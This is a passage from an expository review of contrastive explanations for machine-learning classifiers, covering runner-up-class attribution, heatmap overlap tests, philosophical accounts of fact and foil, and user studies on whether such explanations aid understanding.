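The bars for both classes need a common scale. If the display draws each class's longest bar at full width, cough fills 75% of the width for flu (1.5 out of 2.0) and 100% for cold (1.5 out of 1.5), so it seems to favour cold even though it contributes 1.5 to each. Percentages of each class's total cause the same problem, with cough at 41% for flu and 47% for cold.

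Users cannot subtract one heatmap from another by eye. Xie and colleagues show a picture of a screwdriver that a classifier scored as 49% screwdriver and 38% syringe. The separate Grad-CAM heatmaps for the two labels are almost identical, so users can see that both labels refer to the same object, but not which parts of it support each label. The contrastive heatmaps highlight the handle for screwdriver and the shaft for syringe.

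### Attributing the probability

Another option is to explain flu's 60% probability instead of its score. Softmax computes this probability from all three scores, so the attribution reflects both alternatives and nobody has to choose a foil.

Wang and Wang showed what this amounts to. For each feature, take its contribution to the flu score and subtract a weighted average of its contributions to the rivals. Each rival's weight is its share of the probability that flu leaves over:

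weight of cold = e^3.2 / (e^3.2 + e^0.7) ≈ 92%, weight of allergy ≈ 8%

Fever gets 2.0 − (0.92 × 0.5 + 0.08 × (−1.0)) ≈ 1.6, cough gets 0.1 and sneezing gets −1.0. These scores are close to those for "flu over cold" because cold is by far the stronger alternative. An unweighted average would give cough 0.65 because it would count allergy as much as cold.

The softmax formula links the weighted difference above to the probability. If p is the probability of flu, a small rise in the flu score raises p by p × (1 − p) times the rise, and a small rise in a rival's score lowers p by p × the rival's probability times the rise. Adding these effects gives the weighted difference multiplied by p × (1 − p), which is 0.24 here. Gradient-based methods therefore rank features identically whether they explain the probability or the weighted difference. Shapley values for the probability are calculated differently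 and need not be proportional to the weighted difference. For the flu patient, they are about +41 percentage points for fever, +7 for cough and −21 for sneezing, starting from a baseline of 33%.

Wang and Wang tested the idea on image classifiers, including one for 200 bird species. They selected images in which the runner-up had a probability above 10% and blurred everything except the regions that a heatmap marked as support for the runner-up. They then measured the runner-up's share of the top two classes' combined probability. It rose from 29% to 41% with Grad-CAM for the class score and to 78% with Grad-CAM for the probability. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) reproduced the experiment in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* and obtained 46% and 76%, also starting from 29%.

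The numbers hold up, but Eriksson and colleagues had several reservations. They corrected an equation and learned from Wang and Wang that one experiment had used changes to the image three times as large as the paper stated. Their heatmaps also showed much larger areas of negative evidence than the paper's. They considered the main result unsurprising, because the test measures probability and one of the two methods explains probability. Computing heatmaps from the probability was also common practice before 2022. They saw the paper's value in showing that this practice produces a contrastive explanation.

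They also found that the contrast fades when one class dominates. In pictures where the runner-up class had a probability below 10%, the positive regions of the two kinds of heatmap had nearly the same effect. The explanation for the dominant class tends to be several times as strong as those for the other classes, whose contributions partly cancel. Such a heatmap may be little help to someone who wants to know why a confident classifier was wrong. She could instead name the correct class as the foil and ask for a pairwise contrast.

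Eriksson and colleagues had mixed results with vision transformers, a newer type of image network that divides the picture into patches. Most of the Grad-CAM heatmaps made no sense, with or without contrast. A method that traces the network's attention back to the patches worked better. In a dish with both noodles and rice, it highlighted the noodles for pad thai and the rice for a rice dish.

### Only two classes

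Suppose the classifier considers only flu and cold, and gives flu a probability of about 62% and cold 38%. The two probabilities always add up to 100%, so a symptom that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. The Shapley values for flu are about +34 percentage points for fever, −21 for sneezing and 0 for cough. For cold, they are about −34, +21 and 0. The attribution for cold is the attribution for flu with the signs reversed, so it adds no information about the classifier.

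The attributions for the two class scores are not exact opposites, because cough still contributes 1.5 to both. But this shared part has no effect on the probabilities, and Wang and Wang show that a classifier with two scores is equivalent to one that uses only the difference between them. The extra detail in the separate attributions therefore describes how someone built the classifier rather than how it distinguishes flu from cold.

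Explaining the second class can still change what the user sees. If the display lists only the symptoms that support a prediction, the explanation of flu shows only fever, and sneezing appears only in the explanation of cold. A display with plus and minus signs would show both symptoms in one explanation. So if an experiment with two outcomes, such as repaying a loan or defaulting, finds that a second explanation helps people, the gain must come from how the information is presented.

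With more classes, the explanations for the top two are again exact opposites if each is contrasted only with its strongest rival, as in "flu over cold" and "cold over flu". The weighted version avoids this. Cough gets a small positive contribution for both flu and cold because it helps to separate each from allergy.

### Whether heatmaps for competing classes differ

The screwdriver might be an unrepresentative example. Grad-CAM does separate a cat from a dog in the same photograph, because they occupy different places. Other methods fail even at this. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) found that layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method, produced the same heatmap for "zebra" and "African elephant" in a picture with both animals. A contrastive version highlighted only the animal in question.

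Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, measured how common such overlap is. For each picture, they computed one heatmap for the predicted class and one for the runner-up, took the top 5% of pixels in each, and calculated the proportion the two sets shared. A heatmap method passed if a statistical test showed that the median overlap was below 50%. They sampled 1,000 pictures for each combination of network and dataset and kept only those the network classified correctly.

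On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, five established heatmap methods passed in 10 of 20 combinations with four convolutional networks:

| | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Ablation-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Score-CAM | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| LayerCAM | pass | pass | fail | fail |
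| CASE | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Half of the established methods' passes came from DenseNet, and these depended on which layer was used to compute the heatmaps. When Williamson and colleagues used a different late layer, only Score-CAM and CASE still passed. A designer who picks a layer by convention could therefore unknowingly produce heatmaps that don't distinguish the classes.

CASE is a variant of Grad-CAM that takes the gradient of the class score and removes its component along the average gradient of three rival classes. The rivals are the classes the network most often confuses with the target class on validation pictures. They may not include the runner-up for a given picture, so a CASE heatmap shows what is distinctive about the class in general and does not exactly explain why it beat the runner-up.

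The test is lenient. Two random selections of 5% of the pixels would overlap by only about 5%, and two heatmaps with 45% in common would pass even though they would look much alike to most people. Heatmaps that fail are not necessarily nearly identical, although Williamson and colleagues sometimes describe them that way, since an overlap of 60% would also fail. Passing also does not show that the differences are real, because two meaningless heatmaps would pass easily.

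A second experiment addresses this last weakness. Williamson and colleagues masked the top 5% of pixels and measured how far the network's confidence in its prediction fell. The fall should be large if a heatmap marks regions that matter. CASE did about as well as the other methods on DenseNet and ResNet and better than two of them on ConvNeXt. On VGG, masking the CASE regions lowered confidence by 0.132 on average, significantly less than with LayerCAM (0.154) or Score-CAM (0.147). This is expected if some of the strongest evidence supports both classes. In the flu example, removing the cough would lower the flu score by 1.5, but a good contrastive explanation of flu over cold would not mention the cough.

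### Shared evidence in concepts

A heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) applied the subtraction to concepts, meaning recurring visual patterns that an algorithm extracts from a network's internal responses. They extracted ten concepts for each class and attributed the score difference between two classes to these concepts.

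In one example from Visser and colleagues, the network often confused beagles with English foxhounds. Some concepts that mattered for "beagle" in general did little to separate the two breeds, and one favoured foxhound. Visser and colleagues also split each concept's contribution into its effect on the beagle score and its effect on the rival's score. Several concepts added a lot to both the beagle and foxhound scores, presumably because they reflected features common to hounds, so their effects mostly cancelled. More concepts clearly favoured beagle when the rival was the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confused with beagles less often.

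The split shows how a feature affects each class's score, which subtraction alone hides. For the flu patient, it would show cough as +1.5 for flu and +1.5 for cold instead of 0, and fever's +3.0 over allergy as 2.0 points for flu and 1.0 against allergy.

To check the rankings, Visser and colleagues removed the two top-ranked concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes. This shifted the score difference in the predicted direction more than removing two random concepts did. The advantage over a ranking by general importance was clearest for concepts that favoured the rival. The researchers advise caution about the exact size of the contributions, because the concepts only approximate the network's internal responses. The concepts in these experiments also came from the target class alone, so a feature found only in foxhounds might have had no concept to represent it.

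### Which methods people have tried

Wang and Wang, Eriksson and colleagues, Williamson and colleagues, and Visser and colleagues all evaluated their explanations by computation, without testing them on users. Their results concern whether an explanation describes the classifier accurately, but users might not understand even an accurate explanation.

Yin and Neubig ran a simulation test in which participants guessed to which of two possible next words GPT-2 had assigned the higher probability. Participants saw the beginning of the sentence and, except in the comparison condition, an explanation. Contrastive explanations significantly improved their guesses. But each explanation concerned the prediction they had to guess, so the test does not show that they could have predicted the model's output for a new sentence without an explanation.

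Xie and colleagues compared side-by-side and contrastive heatmaps. They recruited 60 postgraduates on a machine-learning course and 60 first-year undergraduates with no experience training machine-learning models, and randomly assigned each person to one of three methods. Participants saw a picture with heatmaps for two easily confused labels, and had to match the heatmaps to the labels and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

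| | Postgraduates: correct | Confidence | Undergraduates: correct | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate heatmaps side by side | 45% | 1.6 | 40% | 1.4 |
| Earlier contrastive method | 57% | 2.6 | 51% | 2.8 |
| Two-stage contrastive method | 83% | 3.6 | 75% | 3.4 |

Guessing would give about 50%, so the separate heatmaps were useless for this task, and people's low confidence suggests that they knew it. The undergraduates who saw the earlier contrastive method were twice as confident as those with separate heatmaps but did no better than chance. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*, also report that users were more confident with their contrastive heatmaps than with standard ones, but confidence alone is not evidence that the users were right.

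The gain from the two-stage method is large for groups of 20, but heatmaps do better on this task when they look different from each other and fit what people already know about the objects. In one picture, the heatmap for "ambulance" covered a red cross and the one for "police van" did not. Anyone could match these labels without learning how the classifier treats other vehicles.

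## The argument that alternatives make a decision understandable

A contrastive explanation can be accurate about the classifier and still be useless to the doctor who reads it. The reasons for expecting it to help her come mostly from philosophy and psychology. Set out in steps, the argument for explaining the runner-up class is:

1. People who ask why P happened usually want to know why P happened rather than Q.
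2. For a classifier's prediction, Q is the runner-up class.
3. What separates P from Q is shorter and more relevant than a full list of what contributed to P.
4. So explaining why the runner-up lost makes the decision more understandable.

A long line of scholarship supports premise 1. Premise 2 is an assumption about users that is often false, and premise 3 is true of only some explanations.

### Fact and foil

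In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton asks why people cite some causes of an event and not others. Oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, yet people normally cite only the spark. Different people also cite different causes of the same event. An Indian peasant may explain a famine by the drought, while someone at the World Health Organization may explain it by the government's failure to store food. Lipton argues that they are answering different questions. The drought explains why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why the famine is in India rather than in other countries.

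Philosophers disagree about how a cause explains one outcome rather than another. On one account, which Lipton attributes to Dennis Temple, we explain the outcome and then observe that it ruled out the alternative. But then whatever explained why Johnson won a race would explain equally well why he beat each of his rivals. If he took steroids, that may explain why he beat a runner who took none, but not why he beat one who also took them.

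David Lewis proposed that we should cite a cause of the outcome that would not have been a cause of the foil. In his example, an invitation from Monash University explains why he went there rather than to Oxford. Having good friends at Monash does not explain it, because he had good friends at Oxford too. Similarly, the cough in the flu example does not explain why the prediction is flu rather than cold, because it supports both equally.

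Lipton objected that the Monash invitation would pass Lewis's test even if Oxford had also invited him, although it would not then explain the choice. He proposed instead that the cause must have no counterpart for the foil. The Monash invitation therefore explains the choice only if Oxford did not invite Lewis.

Neither rule fits a classifier exactly. Fever adds 2.0 to the flu score but also 0.5 to the cold score, so Lewis's rule would exclude it, even though it is the main reason flu scored higher. Lipton's rule works best with two actual cases to compare, and here there is one patient with one fever. Lipton acknowledged this difficulty with the example of a thermometer whose mercury rose rather than fell, and he left open what to do when several differences favor different outcomes. Contrastive attribution deals with both problems by subtraction. This seems a natural extension of the philosophers'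 idea, but their examples depend on whether a cause is present or absent, and they give no rule for weighing amounts.

### Miller's review

Tim Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, urged AI researchers to use this literature instead of relying on their own intuitions about good explanations. He surveyed over 250 publications on how people explain things to one another and highlighted four findings:

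- People ask why something happened in contrast to a particular foil.
- They expect one or two selected causes, and rarely a complete account.
- They find causes more satisfying than probabilities or statistical generalisations.
- They explain things as part of a conversation, and adapt the explanation to what they think the listener believes.

The finding about foils is premise 1, and the finding about selection supports premise 3. The other findings raise problems for designing a display of alternatives. "Cold, 37%" gives the doctor a probability but no cause, so on Miller's account it should explain little by itself. And if a good explanation depends on what the listener believes, a foil chosen only from the class scores cannot suit every user.

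The review also concerns how people explain things to each other. To extend it to machines, Miller cites de Graaf and Malle, who argue that people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect the same kind of explanation from them. That is plausible, but the user of a disease classifier may also have questions she would never ask a colleague, such as whether the program used the temperature at all.

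### Objections to the first premise

A patient who hears that she has flu may ask "why?" with no alternative in mind. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper by Miller and colleagues, reports that most philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists in the field see an implicit contrast even in such questions. A contrast is always available, since "why flu?" can be read as "why flu rather than not flu?". But this makes premise 1 only trivially true, because "not flu" gives a designer no reason to display a cold.

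Lipton suggests that people prefer a specific foil because naming a rival narrows down the possibilities. To explain why Johnson won rather than did not win, we would have to know what would have been different beforehand if he had not won, and there are too many possibilities. This reason is weaker for a classifier, where we can answer the general question without a foil by attributing the probability of flu to the input features.

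Other philosophers hold that contrastive questions reduce to ordinary ones, so someone who explains why P occurred and why Q did not has already explained why P occurred rather than Q. Even if they are right, the doctor who sees full attributions for flu and cold still has to subtract one set from the other herself. Premise 1 can still hold as a claim about what people want to know, whatever the logical form of their questions.

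A more damaging objection is that the foil doesn't have to be another class. Many of Lipton's examples compare two cases, such as India with other countries, or Smith, who developed paresis (a complication of syphilis), with Jones, who did not. A doctor might similarly ask why this patient has flu when yesterday's patient with the same cough had a cold. To answer that, a designer would use yesterday's patient as the baseline. Premise 1 therefore supports some comparison, but the runner-up class is only one option.

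### Is the runner-up what the user had in mind?

*Explainable AI* describes the foil as the case that the person expected. A classifier's second-highest score may or may not belong to that case.

Suppose the doctor expected an allergy, which came third with 3%. If she sees only why the model ranked flu above cold, she may wrongly conclude that the cough did not help rule out an allergy. With three classes, a designer can avoid this by showing both contrasts. With a thousand classes there would be 999 contrasts, so the user would have to name her foil, the class she expected instead.

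Suppose a classifier gives a patient's probabilities as flu 96%, cold 3% and allergy 1%. A doctor who expected flu has no reason to wonder about a cold, so explaining why the classifier ranked cold below flu would only take up her time. A doctor who expected a cold especially needs that explanation, because she and the classifier disagree strongly. The 3% alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to show the explanation.

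*Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions* (Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with an even less likely alternative. A decision tree, which classifies cases by checking one feature after another, predicted that a childcare centre would give a child priority. Most people would expect the child to go on the waiting list, because the child already had good childcare. In the data, 54% of children with good childcare went on the waiting list and only 11% got priority. But this child also had average health and parents with challenging jobs, and the tree predicted priority with near certainty for such children. The waiting list was a sensible foil even though the tree gave it almost no probability.

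The opposite problem arises when two classes are nearly identical. Suppose the designers divide flu into influenza A and influenza B, and a patient gets 45% for A, 43% for B, 9% for cold and 3% for allergy. The runner-up is influenza B, and the two scores differ by less than 0.05. If both types need the same treatment, the doctor gains nothing from learning what separates them. She probably wants to know why the classifier predicted either flu rather than a cold. The designers could merge the two types before choosing the foil, much as Xie and colleagues grouped labels into clusters. But they should not do this automatically, because two classes that a classifier can barely distinguish may need different treatments.

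Premise 2 therefore holds when the user's expectations roughly follow the classifier's ranking. This is a reasonable assumption for an expert using a good classifier on a difficult case. It is least reasonable when the user disagrees with the classifier, which is when she is most likely to ask for an explanation.

### An experiment with predicted foils

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. They argue that the class closest to the prediction in the model may have little to do with how people think about the task, and they tried to predict the foil from human behaviour instead.

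Their participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. One was Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who is not very active, likes indoor group activities, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommended pilates. An ordinary explanation described how pilates suited her fitness, goals and preferences. A contrastive explanation first named resistance training as the exercise many people would choose, then compared it with pilates, which might build less muscle but would do more for her flexibility. It left out her fitness and preferences, which the two exercises suited equally well.

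Buçinca and colleagues predicted the foil with a simple model trained on choices they had collected from people working without AI. The foil was the exercise this model ranked highest, apart from the one the AI recommended. A second model, trained on an exercise expert's judgements, supplied weights for intensity, goals and preferences. The researchers multiplied each exercise's features by these weights and subtracted one result from the other, as in contrastive attribution. GPT-4 turned the differences into prose.

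The researchers recruited 800 adults in the United States, kept 628 for the analysis, and randomly assigned each to one of five conditions. Participants did five tasks without AI, then 14 in their assigned condition, then another five without AI. The researchers measured learning as the share of correct answers in the last five tasks, adjusted for performance in the first five. The simulated AI gave the right answer 71.4% of the time.

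| Condition | Foil | Correct in the final test | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | None | 39% | 58% |
| Contrastive, random foil | Any other exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrastive, user-entered foil | The participant's own first choice | 43% | 59% |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | A likely human choice | 47% | 58% |

Participants with predicted foils learned significantly more than those with ordinary explanations (p = 0.02). The difference was eight percentage points, or 0.4 of a question on a five-question test. All three kinds of contrastive explanation produced significantly more learning than no AI, but ordinary explanations did not. Buçinca and colleagues excluded participants who scored below 20% only if they had AI support, so the gaps between the group without AI and the others may be somewhat too large.

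The evidence that the choice of foil mattered is weaker. The predicted foil beat the random one by six points, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09 after correction for multiple comparisons). Buçinca and colleagues suggest that even a random exercise from the list was worth considering because it met some of the character's needs. A random disease from a medical textbook would probably be a much worse foil.

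Participants who entered their own choice did not learn significantly more than those given ordinary explanations, and did not differ significantly from those given predicted foils. One might have expected a participant's own choice to be the best foil, since it does not have to be predicted. The condition may have been weakened because, when a participant's choice matched the AI's, there was nothing to contrast and the participant saw an ordinary explanation.

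Contrastive explanations did not improve the decisions people made with the AI's help. During the 14 tasks, participants were right 58% of the time with ordinary explanations, 56% with predicted foils and 57% with their own choice as the foil. None of these differences was significant, and all three groups would have done better by accepting every recommendation. Over-reliance was about the same in every group with AI.

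The experiment's design may partly explain the over-reliance. Whenever the AI was wrong, its recommendation was the exercise that people most often chose by mistake, and the predicted foil was the next most likely mistake. Participants therefore compared two wrong answers and may have settled for the better one. The experiment did not test cases where the foil was the right answer, although a runner-up class often is right when a classifier errs.

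Participants who saw a contrastive explanation before deciding, with either a predicted or a random foil, reported feeling more autonomous than those who saw ordinary explanations, and about equally competent. The group that had to choose first and then read why the AI's choice was better felt less competent and less connected to the AI than the other groups with AI. It also felt less autonomous than the groups that saw a contrast before deciding. Ratings of enjoyment and mental effort did not differ significantly between conditions.

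Some people benefited more than others. With predicted foils, people who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking got 52% of the final test right, while those who scored low got 42%.

This is good evidence that a contrast can teach people something about a task. It supports premise 2 much less, because no group saw the AI's own second choice as the foil. It also does not show whether participants understood the AI any better, because they learned to choose exercises and nobody asked them to predict the AI's recommendations. Finally, no group saw a recommendation without an explanation, so we cannot tell how much the ordinary explanation contributed.

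### Is the difference shorter?

*Explainable AI* cites Lipton's 1990 paper *Contrastive Explanation* for the point that a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a request for all the causes. Someone who wants to know why P happened rather than Q needs to find only the difference between them, and can ignore every cause they share. With a classifier, this reduces work only for the reader, because the software still has to compute the contributions to both scores, or at least to their difference, before it can leave anything out.

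How much shorter a contrast makes the list of features depends on how many of them cancel. For the flu patient, "flu over cold" drops the cough and leaves two of the three symptoms, while "flu over allergy" leaves all three. A contrast can also be longer than the list it replaces. If the classifier also considered itchy eyes, and these added 1.0 to the allergy score and nothing to the flu score, they would be missing from the contributions to flu but would appear in the contrast with allergy. So premise 3 is most likely to hold for two similar classes that share much of their evidence.

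The contrast may also be more relevant even when it is no shorter. Maruf and colleagues ran two studies of which explanations people prefer. In one, 83 participants judged predictions about childcare places or about whether customers would leave a telephone company. They first guessed the outcome, then saw the prediction with two explanations side by side. The basic explanation listed the features on the decision tree's path to its prediction. The other added a passage about a likely expectation and why it was wrong, as in the case of the child with good childcare.

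For childcare places, participants preferred the contrastive explanation in 112 of 205 judgements and the basic one in 45. In the remaining cases, they liked both or neither. For telephone customers, they preferred the contrastive explanation in 117 of 252 judgements and the basic one in 78. But the contrastive explanations were about twice as long, averaging 60 words compared with 29. Length was probably not the only reason for the preference, because one type of contrastive explanation did no better than the basic one. In that type, participants read that a feature had not had its expected effect, although the predicted outcome was the expected one.

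The benefit also depended on whether the prediction surprised participants, as premise 1 would suggest. For predictions about telephone customers, participants preferred the contrastive explanation only when their own guess had differed from the prediction. For predictions about childcare places, they preferred it in either case, but when they had guessed correctly, they also found that it contained more irrelevant, misleading or contradictory information.

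In the other study by Maruf and colleagues, 89 participants imagined being patients whom a decision tree had classified as at high or low risk of heart disease. After a basic explanation, they picked at least three of six follow-up questions to help them reach a goal. When the goal was to understand the prediction, the most popular question was how to get the other prediction. The question of why the tree had not made the other prediction ranked third for that goal, fourth for changing the prediction, and last for keeping it.

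The two questions led to different answers. A 57-year-old man who asked why he was not at low risk read that about 60% of men in his age range with his level of HDL cholesterol were at low risk, but that his total cholesterol was high. If he asked how to get a low-risk prediction, he read that lower total cholesterol or optimal HDL cholesterol would be enough. The second answer is a counterfactual explanation, which people seem to want even when they don't plan to change anything. Each goal came with a different patient, so the patients may explain some of the differences between goals.

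In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) found counterfactual explanations much less popular. Their respondents repeatedly chose between a counterfactual explanation and one that ranked features by importance. Some rankings listed only the features that supported the decision, while others also included those that counted against it. From this, the researchers estimated how much each format added to an explanation's appeal, on a scale where the three formats average zero.

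In the first study, with 216 respondents, the ranking of supporting features scored 0.77 for online advertisements and the counterfactual explanation scored −0.44, but the formats did not differ significantly for refused loans. The second study, with 960 respondents, also included granted loans, for which the counterfactual explanation scored −0.92 (small loans) and −1.00 (mortgages), well below both rankings. For refused loans, the formats again did not differ significantly, so respondents no longer disliked counterfactual explanations but did not prefer them either.

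Ramon and colleagues expected this pattern because people tend to favour positive information. A counterfactual explanation shows successful applicants how they could have failed and rejected applicants how they could have succeeded. The finding applies only indirectly to runner-up classes, because a loan decision has two outcomes, and Buçinca and colleagues note that contrastive and counterfactual explanations are less distinct in such cases. When the possible classes are flu, cold and allergy, a doctor might dislike reading how the patient's symptoms would have to change but still want to know why cold came second.

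The results also fit poorly with the claim that shorter explanations are better. Respondents generally preferred explanations with six features to those with three, and the difference was significant except for refusals of small loans. They might have found 20 features too many, but the experiment did not test explanations that long.

### Liking an explanation and understanding it

None of these preferences shows that anyone understood a classifier better. Respondents in the study by Ramon and colleagues chose the explanation they thought an imagined consumer would prefer, but never had to use it. Participants in the childcare study by Maruf and colleagues agreed more strongly that the contrastive explanation helped them understand the AI's reasoning (3.61 against 3.02 on a five-point scale), but the researchers did not test whether it had.

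People can like an explanation for reasons unrelated to understanding. Maruf and colleagues cite work by Tania Lombrozo in which people generally preferred longer explanations, particularly those containing jargon. Buçinca and colleagues measured opinions and learning in the same people and found that learning was unrelated to how competent or autonomous they felt. Participants given ordinary explanations learned less than those given explanations with predicted foils, but felt about as competent.

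Preferences still matter to a designer, since people may ignore a display they dislike, but the premises alone do not show that alternatives make a decision understandable. In *Contrastive Explanation*, Lipton describes understanding as simply more knowledge of a thing and its causes. By that standard, a contrast that replaces the full list of contributing features can leave the doctor knowing less, because it hides the evidence common to both diseases. Showing the contrast alongside the full list gives her more to learn from, but the explanation is no longer brief, as the argument promised. Experiments, such as those of Lim and colleagues on "why not" explanations, are needed to find out whether users learn more about a system from such explanations.

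## Whether users understand the classifier better

Researchers can test whether users understand a classifier by asking them to predict its output, give the reasons for its output, or recognise when its output is wrong. A user may be able to do one of these without the others. For example, if a classifier predicts flu for every patient with a fever, a doctor who has noticed this can predict its output for those patients without knowing what a cough contributes. Researchers usually use rating scales to measure whether users feel they understand the classifier, which is different from having any of these abilities.

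### "Why" and "why not"

Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009), in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, tested whether explaining the outcome that did not occur teaches people how a system works. Context-aware systems act on information about their users or surroundings, such as readings from a sensor. Participants saw examples of a simple system's inputs and outputs, with or without explanations, and then took a test of how well they understood the system. The second experiment had 158 participants:

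| Explanation | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.7% |
| "Why not" the other outcome | 74.2% |
| "Why" this outcome | 80.0% |

"Why" explanations raised accuracy by 18.3 percentage points, but "why not" explanations raised it by only 12.5. This is surprising because the two were logically equivalent. Suppose a program chooses only between flu and a cold, and predicts flu whenever the patient has a fever. "It predicted flu because she has a fever" and "It did not predict a cold because she has a fever" contain the same information. But someone who reads the second sentence also has to infer that, since fever rules out a cold and flu is the only other option, fever leads to flu. Over many examples, some people will skip that step or get it backwards. This may explain the smaller gain, though test accuracy alone cannot confirm it.

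With three classes, the two sentences are no longer equivalent. A user who knows why the classifier did not predict a cold still can't tell whether it predicted flu or allergy, so users might learn even less about the prediction from a "why not" explanation, though they would learn more about the cold.

Participants who saw the "why not" explanation did not also see the "why" explanation. For a designer with room for only one, "why" is the better choice. The experiment does not show whether people who see "why flu" learn more when they also see "why not a cold", as they would in a display of features and alternatives. Buçinca and colleagues later found that contrastive explanations can teach people a task, but did not test whether people could predict the AI's output.

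Lim and colleagues also used a system simple enough that a short explanation could describe it exactly. Explanations of neural networks are usually approximations, and the experiments described below mostly found smaller effects or none.

### Predicting the output

A simulation test can overstate how well people understand a classifier if the explanation gives away the answer. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, give the example of a classifier that detects birds. If the heatmap always covers the upper half of the picture when the classifier finds a bird and the lower half when it doesn't, people can predict the output perfectly from the heatmap without knowing anything about how the classifier recognises birds. One remedy, which Im and colleagues take from earlier work by Pruthi and colleagues, is to show explanations while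 people learn and remove them for the test.

Im and colleagues gave two tasks to people with experience in machine learning. In the first, participants studied 32 examples of how an image classifier detected buses and trains. They then saw 12 new pictures, each with the classifier's prediction and a copy in which a large area was blurred, and judged whether the blur would change the prediction. In the second, participants compared a classifier trained on correctly labelled pictures with one trained on pictures of cars, vans and trucks wrongly labelled as buses and trains. They said which classifier was more likely to be right about each picture and which they would deploy at a station.

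Some participants saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM or from SmoothGrad, which averages gradient heatmaps over several noisy copies of a picture. Others saw "oracle" heatmaps, which were meant to show the most that any heatmap could achieve. The researchers drew these by simple rules so that most test pictures with the same correct answer had the same highlighting pattern.

| Heatmap | Predicting the effect of blur | Choosing the better classifier |
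|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 67.8% |
| SmoothGrad, learning only | 65.3% | 80.0% |
| Grad-CAM, learning only | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| Oracle, learning only | 54.2% | 72.2% |
| SmoothGrad, learning and test | 63.3% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM, learning and test | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| Oracle, learning and test | 68.1% | 75.6% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, no group differed significantly from the one without heatmaps. This is only weak evidence that heatmaps are useless, because the margins of error are about 9 to 12 percentage points and the reported percentages are consistent with only six people per group. The study could easily have missed a gain of ten points. The oracle results are more informative. People who had a heatmap designed to reveal the answer still got about a quarter to a third of the questions wrong, so they evidently did not know how to read it.

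Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, ran a larger simulation test, with 236 participants. Their AI was a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, and it predicted house prices from ten features. There were therefore no classes and no runner-up, but the experiment did compare feature attributions with counterfactual explanations. Each participant was in one of four groups:

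- The comparison group saw no explanation.
- Another group saw SHAP values for the features.
- The "point" group saw one set of changes to the house that would lower the predicted price by 50,000.
- The "interval" group saw ranges of feature values that would have the same effect.

Participants first estimated the true prices of 20 houses with the AI's prediction and any explanation on the screen. For the next 20 houses, they saw only the features and estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction. After each answer, they saw the true price, the prediction and the explanation, so they had many chances to learn how the AI worked. The groups did not differ significantly in how closely their estimates matched the AI's predictions.

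For the first 20 houses, only the interval group estimated the true prices significantly better than the comparison group. Röber and colleagues treat this as evidence of better understanding, but participants could see the AI's prediction and might have done better by staying closer to it. They also call interval explanations superior to the other types, although the differences between the explanation groups were not significant. The simulation test is a better measure of understanding, and the intervals made no detectable difference to its results.

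Dinu, Bigham and Kolter tested feature attributions on house prices and found that the attributions helped people little and sometimes made their performance worse, according to *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021).

### Learning what does not matter

One simulation test, in *Relevant Irrelevance* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2024), did find a clear gain from alterfactual explanations, which show users the features that make no difference. An alterfactual explanation changes an input's irrelevant features as much as possible without changing the prediction or the input's distance from the decision boundary, the point at which the prediction would change.

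If the invented classifier considers only flu and cold, cough does not affect which one it predicts. Without the cough, the patient's flu score falls from 3.7 to 2.2 and her cold score from 3.2 to 1.7, so flu still leads by 0.5. An alterfactual explanation would show the same patient without a cough. A counterfactual explanation would show her without a fever, which changes the prediction to a cold.

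Mertes and colleagues used a neural network that classifies small grey pictures of shoes as ankle boots or sneakers. Another network generated the explanations. Its alterfactual pictures changed features such as the shoe's colour or the width of a boot's shaft, while its counterfactual pictures added or removed the shaft. The researchers randomly assigned 131 people, aged 18 to 29, to see alterfactual pictures, counterfactual pictures, both or neither. Participants predicted the classifier's output for eight shoes and learned the correct answer after each one.

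Mertes and colleagues found that people shown alterfactual explanations predicted the classifier's output better than people shown no explanation, by 0.79 standard deviations. For people shown both alterfactual and counterfactual explanations, the gain was 0.97. Both groups also did significantly better than people shown only counterfactual explanations, but seeing both types was not significantly better than seeing only alterfactual ones. Counterfactual explanations alone produced no significant gain over no explanation.

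The explanations were on the screen while participants made their predictions, so they may have given away the answers. An alterfactual picture nearly always gets the same prediction as the original, so a participant who sees an ambiguous shoe next to an alterfactual version that looks like a boot has good reason to guess "boot". A counterfactual picture also gives a clue, but it shows the opposite class, so the participant has to reverse it. This extra step may explain part of the gap here, and it may also have lowered the "why not" scores in Lim and colleagues' study.

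The eight shoes in the test were also unusual. The classifier classified 96.7% of shoes correctly overall but misclassified half of these eight. Guessing from the look of the shoe would therefore have worked poorly, which makes the test harder and more informative. However, participants saw far more errors than they would in normal use.

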